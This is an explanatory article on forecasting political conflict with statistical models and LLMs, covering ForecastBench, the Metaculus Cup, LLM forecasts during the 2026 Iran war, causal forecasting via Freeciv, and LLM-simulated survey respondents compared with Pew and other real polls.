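An ordinary statistical model has the opposite problem with Sweden. If it estimates the chance of each transition from Sweden's own record, it gives war a probability of zero. That record alone doesn't justify the estimate, because a country with a small risk of conflict could also stay at peace for 420 months. With a risk of 0.1% a month, or about 1.2% a year, it would have a 66% chance of doing so. Even with a risk of 8% a year, it would have about a 5% chance.

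Borrowing cases from other countries, as Goldstone and colleagues did, works when the new case resembles old ones in the ways that matter, but some events have no good match anywhere in the data. Retraining needs at least one example of the outcome, and drift monitoring can detect the event only after it has happened. A fast-adapting model would copy the event into its next forecast, too late to warn anyone. Conformal prediction ranks past errors, none of which came from this kind of event. A model's output also may not show that a case is new. A decision tree, for example, gives every case the forecast of an existing group, even if the case doesn't belong there.

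Iran in March 2026 came close to this situation. The Islamic Republic had replaced a supreme leader only once before, in 1989, after a natural death in peacetime. No dataset contained a case of such a state losing its leader during a foreign attack. A modeller could have treated the case as a succession in an autocracy or as a war against a much stronger enemy, and the two approaches would have given different probabilities of collapse. Choosing between them requires a judgement about how the Iranian state holds together, which a modeller can't derive from past frequencies.

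## How large language models forecast political events, and how well

An LLM forecaster attempts that judgement much as a careful analyst would. It takes a question, such as whether Iran's regime will fall before 2027, gathers evidence and works towards a probability. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen wrote in their newsletter, Telling the Future, in August 2026 that an LLM can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. A year earlier, the same writer had thought that LLMs could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

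### From a question to a probability

Most of these systems follow similar steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which ranked first in July 2026. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent articles and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

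Splitting a question helps because the parts are easier to research. With invented numbers, a forecaster could divide the Iranian question according to whether the war resumes:

P(regime falls) = P(war resumes) × P(falls if it resumes) + P(truce holds) × P(falls if it holds)

= 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2

This step is central to RAND's ISF, which RAND completed in February 2026, according to The Economist. In RAND's published procedure for human teams, analysts choose questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer would change the forecast. Whether the war resumes is a good question because the answer moves the forecast from 20% to either 35% or 10%, but whether Iran replaces its oil minister probably isn't. If an answer surprises the analysts, they recheck the assumptions behind their scenarios. RAND used to collect probabilities from several thousand analysts, experts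 and members of the public through the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has ended.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs its own searches of high-quality news sources, so it can base each query on what the last one found. The main advantage of such systems over people seems to be how widely they can search. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled data.

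The system also needs a base rate. For example, a member of Sentinel, a group of human forecasters, estimated one for regime change in Iran by counting cases in nearby countries over 25 years. He found four: a change of regime in Afghanistan, the fall of Syria's regime, the US invasion of Iraq, and arguably a partial change in Lebanon. He estimated a rate of 2% to 4% a year, which fits four cases among four to eight countries. Counting 16 countries with no further cases would have given 1%, so the estimate depends heavily on which countries are considered similar.

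RAND's 20% estimate covered roughly the last eight months of 2026. At 3% a year, the base rate for eight months is about 2%, and going from 2% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 12. That increase is justified only if the news is about 12 times as likely if the regime is going to fall as if it is going to survive. A war and the death of the supreme leader may well meet that standard, but there are too few historical cases to check.

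Averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors, as it does in the VIEWS ensemble, and the gain can be calculated exactly:

Brier score of the average = average of the Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 45%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores average 0.084, but their average forecast, 25%, does better, scoring about 0.062. The improvement equals the variance of the three forecasts, 0.022, so averaging helps only when the forecasts differ. Running one model three times therefore helps less than running three models that make different mistakes. In Alur and colleagues' system, a supervising model reconciles the different forecasts.

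Their last step is a statistical correction for biases that LLMs tend to have. A common correction, called Platt scaling, learns two numbers, a and b, from past forecasts:

log odds of the corrected forecast = a × log odds of the original + b

With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%, which improves the forecasts of an underconfident LLM. But this correction is itself a small fixed model. If the LLM was underconfident in a calm year and would be overconfident in a crisis, the correction would make its crisis forecasts worse.

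### Reading instead of retraining

This procedure might avoid the main weakness of fixed models, which can learn about concept drift only from outcomes. After the reform that took live ammunition away from the police, for example, a statistical model would need data from several new protests to detect its effect, but an LLM forecaster could read about the reform on the day it passed and lower its forecast before the next protest.

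It still has to use a model whose training text ended earlier to estimate how much the reform will matter. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* reports that news improves LLM forecasts but also introduces errors, including recency bias (giving the latest headline too much weight), rumour anchoring (staying close to an unconfirmed report) and definition drift (answering a slightly different question, such as whether Iran's supreme leader will leave office instead of whether the regime will fall). Searching also cannot find unreported events, such as most of the deaths in Khartoum.

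Starting from base rates is also risky when a field stops following its past pattern. The blog Astral Codex Ten noted in 2026 that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and since AI abilities tend to improve together, these misses could reflect one large mistake rather than many separate ones. But we would expect such misses from a method that starts with how often something has happened before and adjusts only slightly. Forecasts about a state that has just lost its ruler in a war may have the same problem.

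### ForecastBench

The largest body of evidence on accuracy comes from ForecastBench, which tests forecasts of events that have not yet happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it with new questions every two weeks. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, and the two halves count equally in the overall score. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from series such as share prices, Wikipedia statistics and ACLED's event counts. Market questions come from forecasting and betting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives an example of a market question from September 2025, which asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of that month.

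AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events, while looking up a lot of data helps on dataset questions. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

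To check the claim of parity, the Institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The tests therefore found no clear difference, but they don't rule one out, especially at 0.14, because tests on data this noisy could easily miss a real gap. The Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority.

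These scores also pool conflicts with share prices and sport, so a system could reach parity overall while being worse than people at politics.

### A human baseline from July 2024

The human side of this comparison comes from a single day. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have been settled. The AI systems answered other questions later. To compare the two groups on market questions, the Institute adjusts for difficulty:

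adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi's system scored −0.0220, with an interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. Its lead of 0.0047 is much smaller than the width of either interval.

The adjustment assumes that betting markets were equally accurate in both periods. If they became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, perhaps because traders started using AI, beating them by the same margin would now take more skill, and the comparison would be unfair to the newer systems. The comparison would be unfair to the human forecasters if markets became less accurate.

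Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better than individuals. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services. The median of 39 separate forecasts captures some of the benefit of combining opinions but none of the benefit of discussing them, and a government can get both by hiring a team of superforecasters.

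The Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results are published, parity with superforecasters means matching the forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

### Can the systems beat the price they are given?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with every market question, so a system could score well by repeating the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the current leaders' forecasts also follow the prices closely.

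Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running 527 tests, which is needed because, with so many entries, a few will look better than the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing the corrected test. Both beat the market when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Testing those two individually is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand.

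This test is slightly harsher than it looks, because forecasters received a price that was ten days old by the deadline, but Dominus scored them against the price on the deadline itself. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084, so an entry could improve on the price it received and still count as losing to the market. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than they would have by submitting the older price. However, systems with search tools could have looked up the newer price.

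A forecast can be close to the market price without being a copy, since two good forecasters will often agree. The Institute's own simple entries allow a cleaner comparison because they answered the same questions with and without the price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, their typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These entries lacked the leading systems' tools, so their scores are weak evidence of how well Cassi's system would do without the price. A foreign ministry would need to know that, because many of its questions have no market. The same doubt applies to RAND's 20% forecast for Iran.

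Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system did only as well as the market, and in its explanation for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it at a little over 90%, and the AI at one point put it below 90%. This is weak evidence that the superforecasters had better judgement, because when an event happens, a forecast of 100% improves on a forecast of 90% by only 0.01 on the Brier score.

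Betting with real money provides some evidence on the other side. The company FutureSearch bets where its AI disagrees with the market, and the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that the company's $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. But this is one portfolio over one summer, and we would be less likely to hear about companies that lost money.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. People and AI systems answered the same questions over the same months, so the contest avoids the problem of the old baseline. Luck could explain one first place, but it is less likely to explain three of the top five places unless AI systems made up a large share of the serious entrants.

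The winner, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. He beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them. This suggests that most of the accuracy of such systems comes from the underlying language models, and that any ministry or militia could have something nearly as good.

However, the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's team of professionals beat the AI systems by a large margin in all of Metaculus's quarterly contests, although those were in 2024 and 2025, before the recent improvements. The Cup also isn't mainly about conflict, as its questions included the price of oil, an outbreak of hantavirus, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

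The Cup also tests forecasts only up to four months ahead. ForecastBench results are similarly skewed toward short-term questions, because those are settled first. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that only a fraction of the questions had been settled, most of them with short horizons. Skilled people can forecast further ahead. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI systems haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

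Forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. Partly for this reason, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends asking clusters of near-term questions whose answers give early signs of which future is coming. This replaces one distant forecast with several near ones, but somebody still has to judge how the near events are connected to the distant one, and no contest has scored that judgement.

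### Eleven moments in the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran the best test so far of LLMs in a fast-changing political crisis. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. For each moment they wrote three to five questions, 42 in all, and gave five LLMs only the news published before it, a pool that grew from 158 articles to 1,787. The war began after the models' training ended, so the training text couldn't contain the outcomes.

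The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. They read the news and gave a probability, but they didn't run their own searches or combine several forecasts. The study therefore tested the models' judgement, the core of an LLM forecaster, without most of the other steps.

Li and colleagues scored each answer as 1 minus the distance between the probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster would get 1, and one that always said 50% would get 0.5. The averages for the five models were:

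| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and military spillover | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic shocks | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and the regime | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The models did best, at 0.85, after Qatar halted gas production, and worst, at 0.55, once nine countries were involved and Israel had invaded Lebanon. Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs are more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors. The models' reasoning makes this plausible. When Qatari gas stops, Asian and European buyers bid against each other and the poorest importers run short, and a model can infer each step from general knowledge. It can't infer in the same way whether Britain will join a war. Gemini rated British involvement fairly likely because opposition politicians were demanding it,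 while Claude gave more weight to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

The models also adjusted to a changed situation without retraining, which is a good sign for robustness and what the optimists hoped for. Iran had retaliated weakly in the twelve-day war of June 2025, so a model that copied the latest precedent would have predicted another weak response. The responses from Claude and Gemini included the argument that this precedent no longer applied, because Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and were now less afraid of a wider war. The average score for that moment was 0.80.

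The models were less consistent before the strikes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini treated military action as imminent when asked about it, but favoured diplomacy when another question mentioned sanctions and talks. The models answered each question separately, so their answers could conflict. All five also expected a quick settlement at first, then came to expect a longer war and a messier ending as the fighting spread.

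The scores call for some caution because this measure, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, perhaps partly because it was more cautious. The gap between economics and politics is also based on only 9 economics questions and 7 political ones. For a political event that a model gives a 90% chance, the model's politics average will be 0.11 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, and that difference is about as large as the gap between the two subjects.

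Li and colleagues also counted the outcomes within weeks of the first strikes, when some events had not happened yet. No human forecasters answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether politics is especially hard for LLMs or hard for everyone.

### Twenty-two countries without the news

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) looked at countries that get little news coverage and reported less favorable results. It first measured coverage in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026 by dividing the number of English-language news articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Ukraine had the most articles but also far more events, so its ratio was only 4.2.

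Nemkova then asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The test had 660 cases, with escalation in 132 of them.

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, which included Myanmar, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GPT-4o did not predict escalation in any of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were categorizing countries instead of forecasting.

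A logistic regression did better than Llama or GPT-4o using only eleven features of recent violence, such as the number of deaths, their volatility and whether they were rising. Its inputs didn't identify the country. Its F1 score was 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama, 0.333 for GPT-4o and 0.333 for always predicting escalation. In the least-covered countries, its F1 score was no better than Llama's (0.400 against 0.403), but Llama predicted escalation every time there, while the regression distinguished between months. The regression caught 64% of the escalations in those countries, and 29% of its warnings were right. Llama caught all of them, and 25% of its warnings were right.

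Given only a country's name and a date, a model can't distinguish a quiet month in Somalia from a dangerous one unless it can draw on training text about that month. Otherwise, the best it can do is categorize countries and give each a fixed answer. If escalation follows in a quarter of cases, always answering no gives the highest accuracy, while always answering yes gives the highest F1. The constant answers may therefore reflect how little information the question provides more than the models' forecasting ability.

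When Nemkova added three months of ACLED event counts to the prompts, Llama's F1 fell to 0.252 and GPT-4o's to 0.168. This is more damaging, because a good forecaster shouldn't get worse with more information. The comparison with the regression was still unequal, though. The question was about deaths, and the regression had the recent number of deaths as an input and 968 earlier cases to learn from. The LLMs had no examples to learn from, and their event counts came from an earlier period and didn't include deaths.

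Both models date from 2024, and neither could search for news. Nemkova warns against applying the result to systems that retrieve information. Current LLM forecasters read reports from the month in question, so they may not fail in the same way. But uneven media coverage will probably still affect them to some extent. A search for news about a district in Myanmar will return much less than a search for news about Tel Aviv, and the system may then rely on general assumptions about Myanmar. A fair test would run a current system with search on Nemkova's countries and report the results separately for the least-covered ones.

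### What happens if we impose sanctions?

Even an accurate probability may not help someone make a decision. Telling the Future argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely. For example, a minister told there is a 20% chance of violence will want to know how imposing sanctions would change that chance.

This is a conditional question. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The institute's experts told the blog that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, but that they expected gradual improvement. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months. The weakness may also affect ordinary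 forecasts, since splitting the Iranian question by whether the war resumes requires two conditional probabilities.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a minister. Suppose that 20% of countries are in crisis, and that other governments impose sanctions on 80% of those and on 10% of calm countries. Suppose also that sanctions reduce violence by a fifth, from 50% to 40% in a crisis and from 5% to 4% in a calm country. Two thirds of the countries under sanctions will then be in crisis, so the conditional forecasts are

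P(violence | sanctions) = 0.667 × 0.40 + 0.333 × 0.04 = 28%

P(violence | no sanctions) = 0.053 × 0.50 + 0.947 × 0.05 = 7%

Both are accurate, and together they make it look as if sanctions quadruple the risk. The minister needs a causal forecast, which compares the same mix of countries with and without the policy:

P(violence | do(sanctions)) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 11.2%

P(violence | do(no sanctions)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%

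The "do" means somebody sets the policy from outside, regardless of the state of the country. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, calls one conditional forecast by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 worse than useless to a decision maker, because it relied on a correlation and users might not notice that it did.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested a way to get causal forecasts from conditional ones. A system could estimate the probability of violence with and without sanctions, first for a country in crisis and then for a calm one, and weight the estimates as in the last two lines. Ten yes-or-no background variables would give 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a team of people to work through, but an AI system could do it at modest cost. At least one company already tries something like this, but according to Astral Codex Ten there is no known study of how well it works.

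The method depends on choosing the right variables. If governments impose sanctions because they have secret intelligence that a coup is near, and the system omits that intelligence, sanctions will still look dangerous. Adding every available variable can also cause errors. If sanctions cause violence by triggering capital flight, comparing countries with equal capital flight will hide part of the effect.

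### A strategy game with saved positions

Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because we can observe what happens with the sanctions or without them, but not both. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use Freeciv, a computer game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game and play on from the same position with and without a single change, so they can see both outcomes.

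Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a first version in *ForecastBench-Sim*. Forecasters get a report on a game after 60 turns, with tables of each civilization's treasury, cities, technology and army, and answer questions about turns 90 to 270. For the causal questions, the researchers switched one civilization's government to a republic, or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the game continue. In this pilot, all nine models they compared in detail were slightly more accurate on average when told about the change. Adding conditional wording without changing the game barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's score, which suggests that the wording alone didn't cause the gain.

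The ordinary questions were hard. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They could read the reports, since they answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly. These models are behind the current best, and a model's score in the game is only a rough guide to its score on real events. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings in the game and on ForecastBench's dataset questions was 0.43.

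The game also lets researchers study sudden breaks, which are too rare in the real world to score. Lee and colleagues report an analysis in which models gave a low estimate for each treasury, set so that the true value should fall below it only 10% of the time. At the longest horizons, the true value fell below it about half the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly reverse. This suggests that robustness may not improve automatically as models get better, although the finding concerns series of numbers and may not apply to a question such as whether a regime will fall.

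Future versions could replay the same Freeciv position many times with different random events. If a civilization collapsed in 200 of 1,000 replays, 20% would be the right forecast and 5% would be too low. A single year of Iranian history can't show which forecast was right. But Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues caution that skill at predicting them may not transfer to opponents who adapt. The targets of real sanctions can work out what the sanctions are for, and may hold out longer if they expect the other side to give up first.

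## Whether language models can stand in for populations and leaders

Researchers can use language models as players instead of computer players that follow fixed rules. Each model acts as a particular person, and researchers can combine many of them into a public, a cabinet or a set of rival states.

### How to build a simulated public

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how the American polling organisation built "digital twins" of several thousand members of its survey panel that year. Each twin started as a list of facts about one real person, such as age, income, county, religious attendance and past votes. Pew added 71 of that person's answers from a 2025 survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, then wrote a short reflection on the person to draw out what the raw data implied. Finally, Claude Opus 4.6 answered a new survey as that person,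 one question at a time, with its earlier answers in the prompt to keep them consistent.

An LLM forecaster would directly estimate the share of Americans who approve of, say, a military strike, without simulating respondents. Pew notes that research has generally found direct estimates more accurate. But a simulation gives more detail, because anyone can break the answers down by party or region and the parts will add up to the total.

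Simulation might capture context that a list of variables misses. In the Iranian bread shortage, for example, an LLM simulating a villager with a son in the militia could draw on what it has learned from text about families, soldiers and hunger. Simulation might also stand in for people whom pollsters can't reach. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and even people from the past.

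### Matching individual people

In 2023 Argyle and colleagues reported that simulated Americans reproduced the way political attitudes and votes were distributed across subgroups. Park and colleagues went further in 2024 and built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people. The people and their agents answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and the people answered again two weeks later. Park and colleagues used the second round to adjust the score:

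normalised accuracy = agent's match with the person ÷ person's match with their own earlier answers

Hullman and colleagues report that the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68%.

But an agent can match many answers just by guessing what most people would say. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much personal information improves the match. The study used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, built agents for 500 of them from answers given before 2023, and had the agents predict later answers. With no information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers. With 34 background facts it matched 50.7%. With a summary of past answers plus the most relevant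 of those answers it matched 53.1%, about five percentage points more than with no personal information.

It helped more with the overall spread of answers, cutting the distance between the simulated and real distributions by about 40%. But when Jia and colleagues clustered the real people and the agents separately by their answers, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. A political party that used the agents to find potential supporters would probably look in the wrong places.

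### Predicting the results of experiments

For politics, it matters more whether simulated people react to something new as real people would. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In such an experiment, randomly chosen groups read different texts, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as Americans who had read each text, then calculated the effects the same way.

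The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain the result.

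However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. Correlation does not detect this error, since predictions exactly twice the true size would still have a correlation of 1. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports the approach but reports low correlations for field experiments, which take place in real settings, and for differences in how demographic groups respond. The low correlations for group differences undermine the claim that simulation captures context, because much of political context consists of groups reacting differently to the same event.

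Simulations may also show effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies, in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, depending on the model. A model with both rates would find an effect about equally often whether or not one existed, so its positive results would be worthless as evidence.

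Further training can help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). For studies the models were not trained on, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. But this training makes the method more like the statistical conflict models, and it may depend on past cases as they do.

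### Too little disagreement

Bisbee and colleagues warned in 2024 that simulated answers vary less than real ones and change with small differences in wording and with the date of the model. Pew Research Center's newer, more elaborate twins had similar problems. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports an average error of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. No twin answered that abortion should be illegal in all cases, although 11% of Americans hold that view. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups. Among Republicans, 95% of twins rated Israel favourably, compared with 58% of real people.

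In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, while every answer was chosen by at least one real respondent.

Missing variation matters in politics because major events can depend on a few unusual people. In a version of a classic example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 officers are thinking of defecting, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must defect first. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the officer with a threshold of 0 defects, then the one with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have defected. If a simulation instead gives every officer a threshold of 50, the average barely changes from 49.5, but nobody defects first, so the regime survives.

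Random noise is a poor substitute for real variation in survey answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to three American political surveys. The simulated publics were more polarized than the real ones but less varied within each party. Making the answers noisier did not fix this. Noise makes one simulated person answer differently on different occasions, while much of the real disagreement within a party comes from lasting differences between people. Giving the simulated people such differences helped.

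The choice of model also affects the opinions of a simulated public. On a subset of Pew's questions, GPT-5.1 produced a public with more extreme opinions than Americans hold, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced one that was too moderate. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and that studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version. An apparent shift in simulated public opinion could therefore be due entirely to a change in the model.

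### A true-future test in Baltimore

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran the cleanest test of whether simulated respondents can predict answers to new questions. They built an agent for each of the 1,271 people who had answered the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by giving GPT-4.1 that person's profile and 258 of their answers. In July 2026, they registered the model's predictions for 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, before any new responses existed.

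The main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The agents scored 0.71 on the average answers to the 22 questions, compared with about 0.2 for simple statistical methods using the 2025 answers. They did even better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents (0.88), and fairly well for Black and White residents (0.68). Their predictions for conservatives and liberals had almost no correlation with the real results (0.08), but those two groups differed so little on local matters that even two random halves of the real sample had a correlation of only 0.35.

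The details were much less accurate. The distribution of the agents' answers differed significantly from that of real residents on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the agents reported walking a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents. The agents also reported almost no fear of deportation, averaging 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while residents averaged 0.16. Bafna and colleagues conclude that such simulations can help researchers choose which questions to ask, but can't replace the people who answer them.

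The test rules out memorised answers, but it provides little evidence about what happens when conditions change, because the ranking of average answers hardly changed between the two years (a correlation of 0.98 across 44 questions asked in both). Predicting opinion about a new war is a harder test.

### American opinion after the strikes on Iran

Pew asked its panel about the war with Iran soon after it began in February 2026, and ran the same questions on the twins. The twins' profiles came from before the war. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives these results, in which each party includes people who lean towards it:

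| Opinion | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of the strikes: everyone | 36% | 48% |
| Approve: Democrats | 9% | 9% |
| Approve: Republicans | 67% | 93% |
| War will leave Iranians worse off: everyone | 36% | 55% |
| Worse off: Democrats | 56% | 94% |
| Worse off: Republicans | 17% | 13% |

The twins' answers mostly followed party lines, which was accurate for Democrats' view of the strikes but very inaccurate for Republicans'. A politician who relied on them would have missed that about a third of Republicans did not approve of the war.

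However, the simulation may have been no worse on the war than on other subjects. On the four war questions for which Pew gives details, the errors were between 10 and 19 points, and the average error on all subjects was 12.

Presidential approval is better evidence that the twins were out of date. In February 2025, 47% of Americans approved of Donald Trump's performance. That fell to 37% by January 2026 and 34% by April, mainly because Republicans had become less supportive. Approval among the twins was 46% in both January and April. A random sample of nearly 5,000 people, the number of twins in April, would have had a margin of error of about 1.4 points. But the twins were all the same language model, so they shared its mistakes, and adding more twins would not have corrected them.

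Giving the models recent news might improve the results. The LLMs in Li and colleagues' study of the Iran war revised their expectations when they could read articles about it. But a simulated Republican who reads that many Republicans have doubts might simply copy the poll in the article, just as an LLM forecaster can copy a market price.

### Publics outside the rich West

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and the rest from the Netherlands. Conflict forecasters would more often want to simulate people in Sudan or Iran, where models have less text to learn from and there are fewer surveys to check the results against. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research using language models, describes a study in which Qu and Wang found that ChatGPT simulated public opinion surprisingly well overall, but the quality varied between regions and demographic groups.

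A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with public opinion. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave valid answers to every question about immigration when simulating Americans, but its answers about abortion were invalid for 99.6% of the simulated respondents.

When a language model is asked a question in a country's language, its answer partly reflects opinion in that country. Chupilkin compared models' answers about the war in Ukraine with surveys in 35 countries, and found that answers in a country's official languages favoured Ukraine less where the public viewed Russia more favourably. The correlation was 0.57, so the answers accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. However, the models favoured Ukraine in every language, so an agent that relied on language alone would probably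 get the balance of opinion wrong in a country where most people side with Russia.

### Correcting the simulation with real answers

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying a simulation. Researchers can show that it matched people in one setting and assume that it will match them in a similar one. Or they can survey some real people and use the answers to correct the simulation, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. They argue that only calibration can support firm conclusions, because the first approach can't rule out systematic errors in the new setting. The simplest form of the correction is

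corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

The second average covers people with both answers. Suppose 46% of 5,000 agents approve of a president. In a separate survey of 500 real people, 35% approve, while 47% of their twins do. The corrected estimate is 46 + (35 − 47) = 34%. The correction removes the bias even if opinion has just changed, as long as the 500 people are a random sample of the same population.

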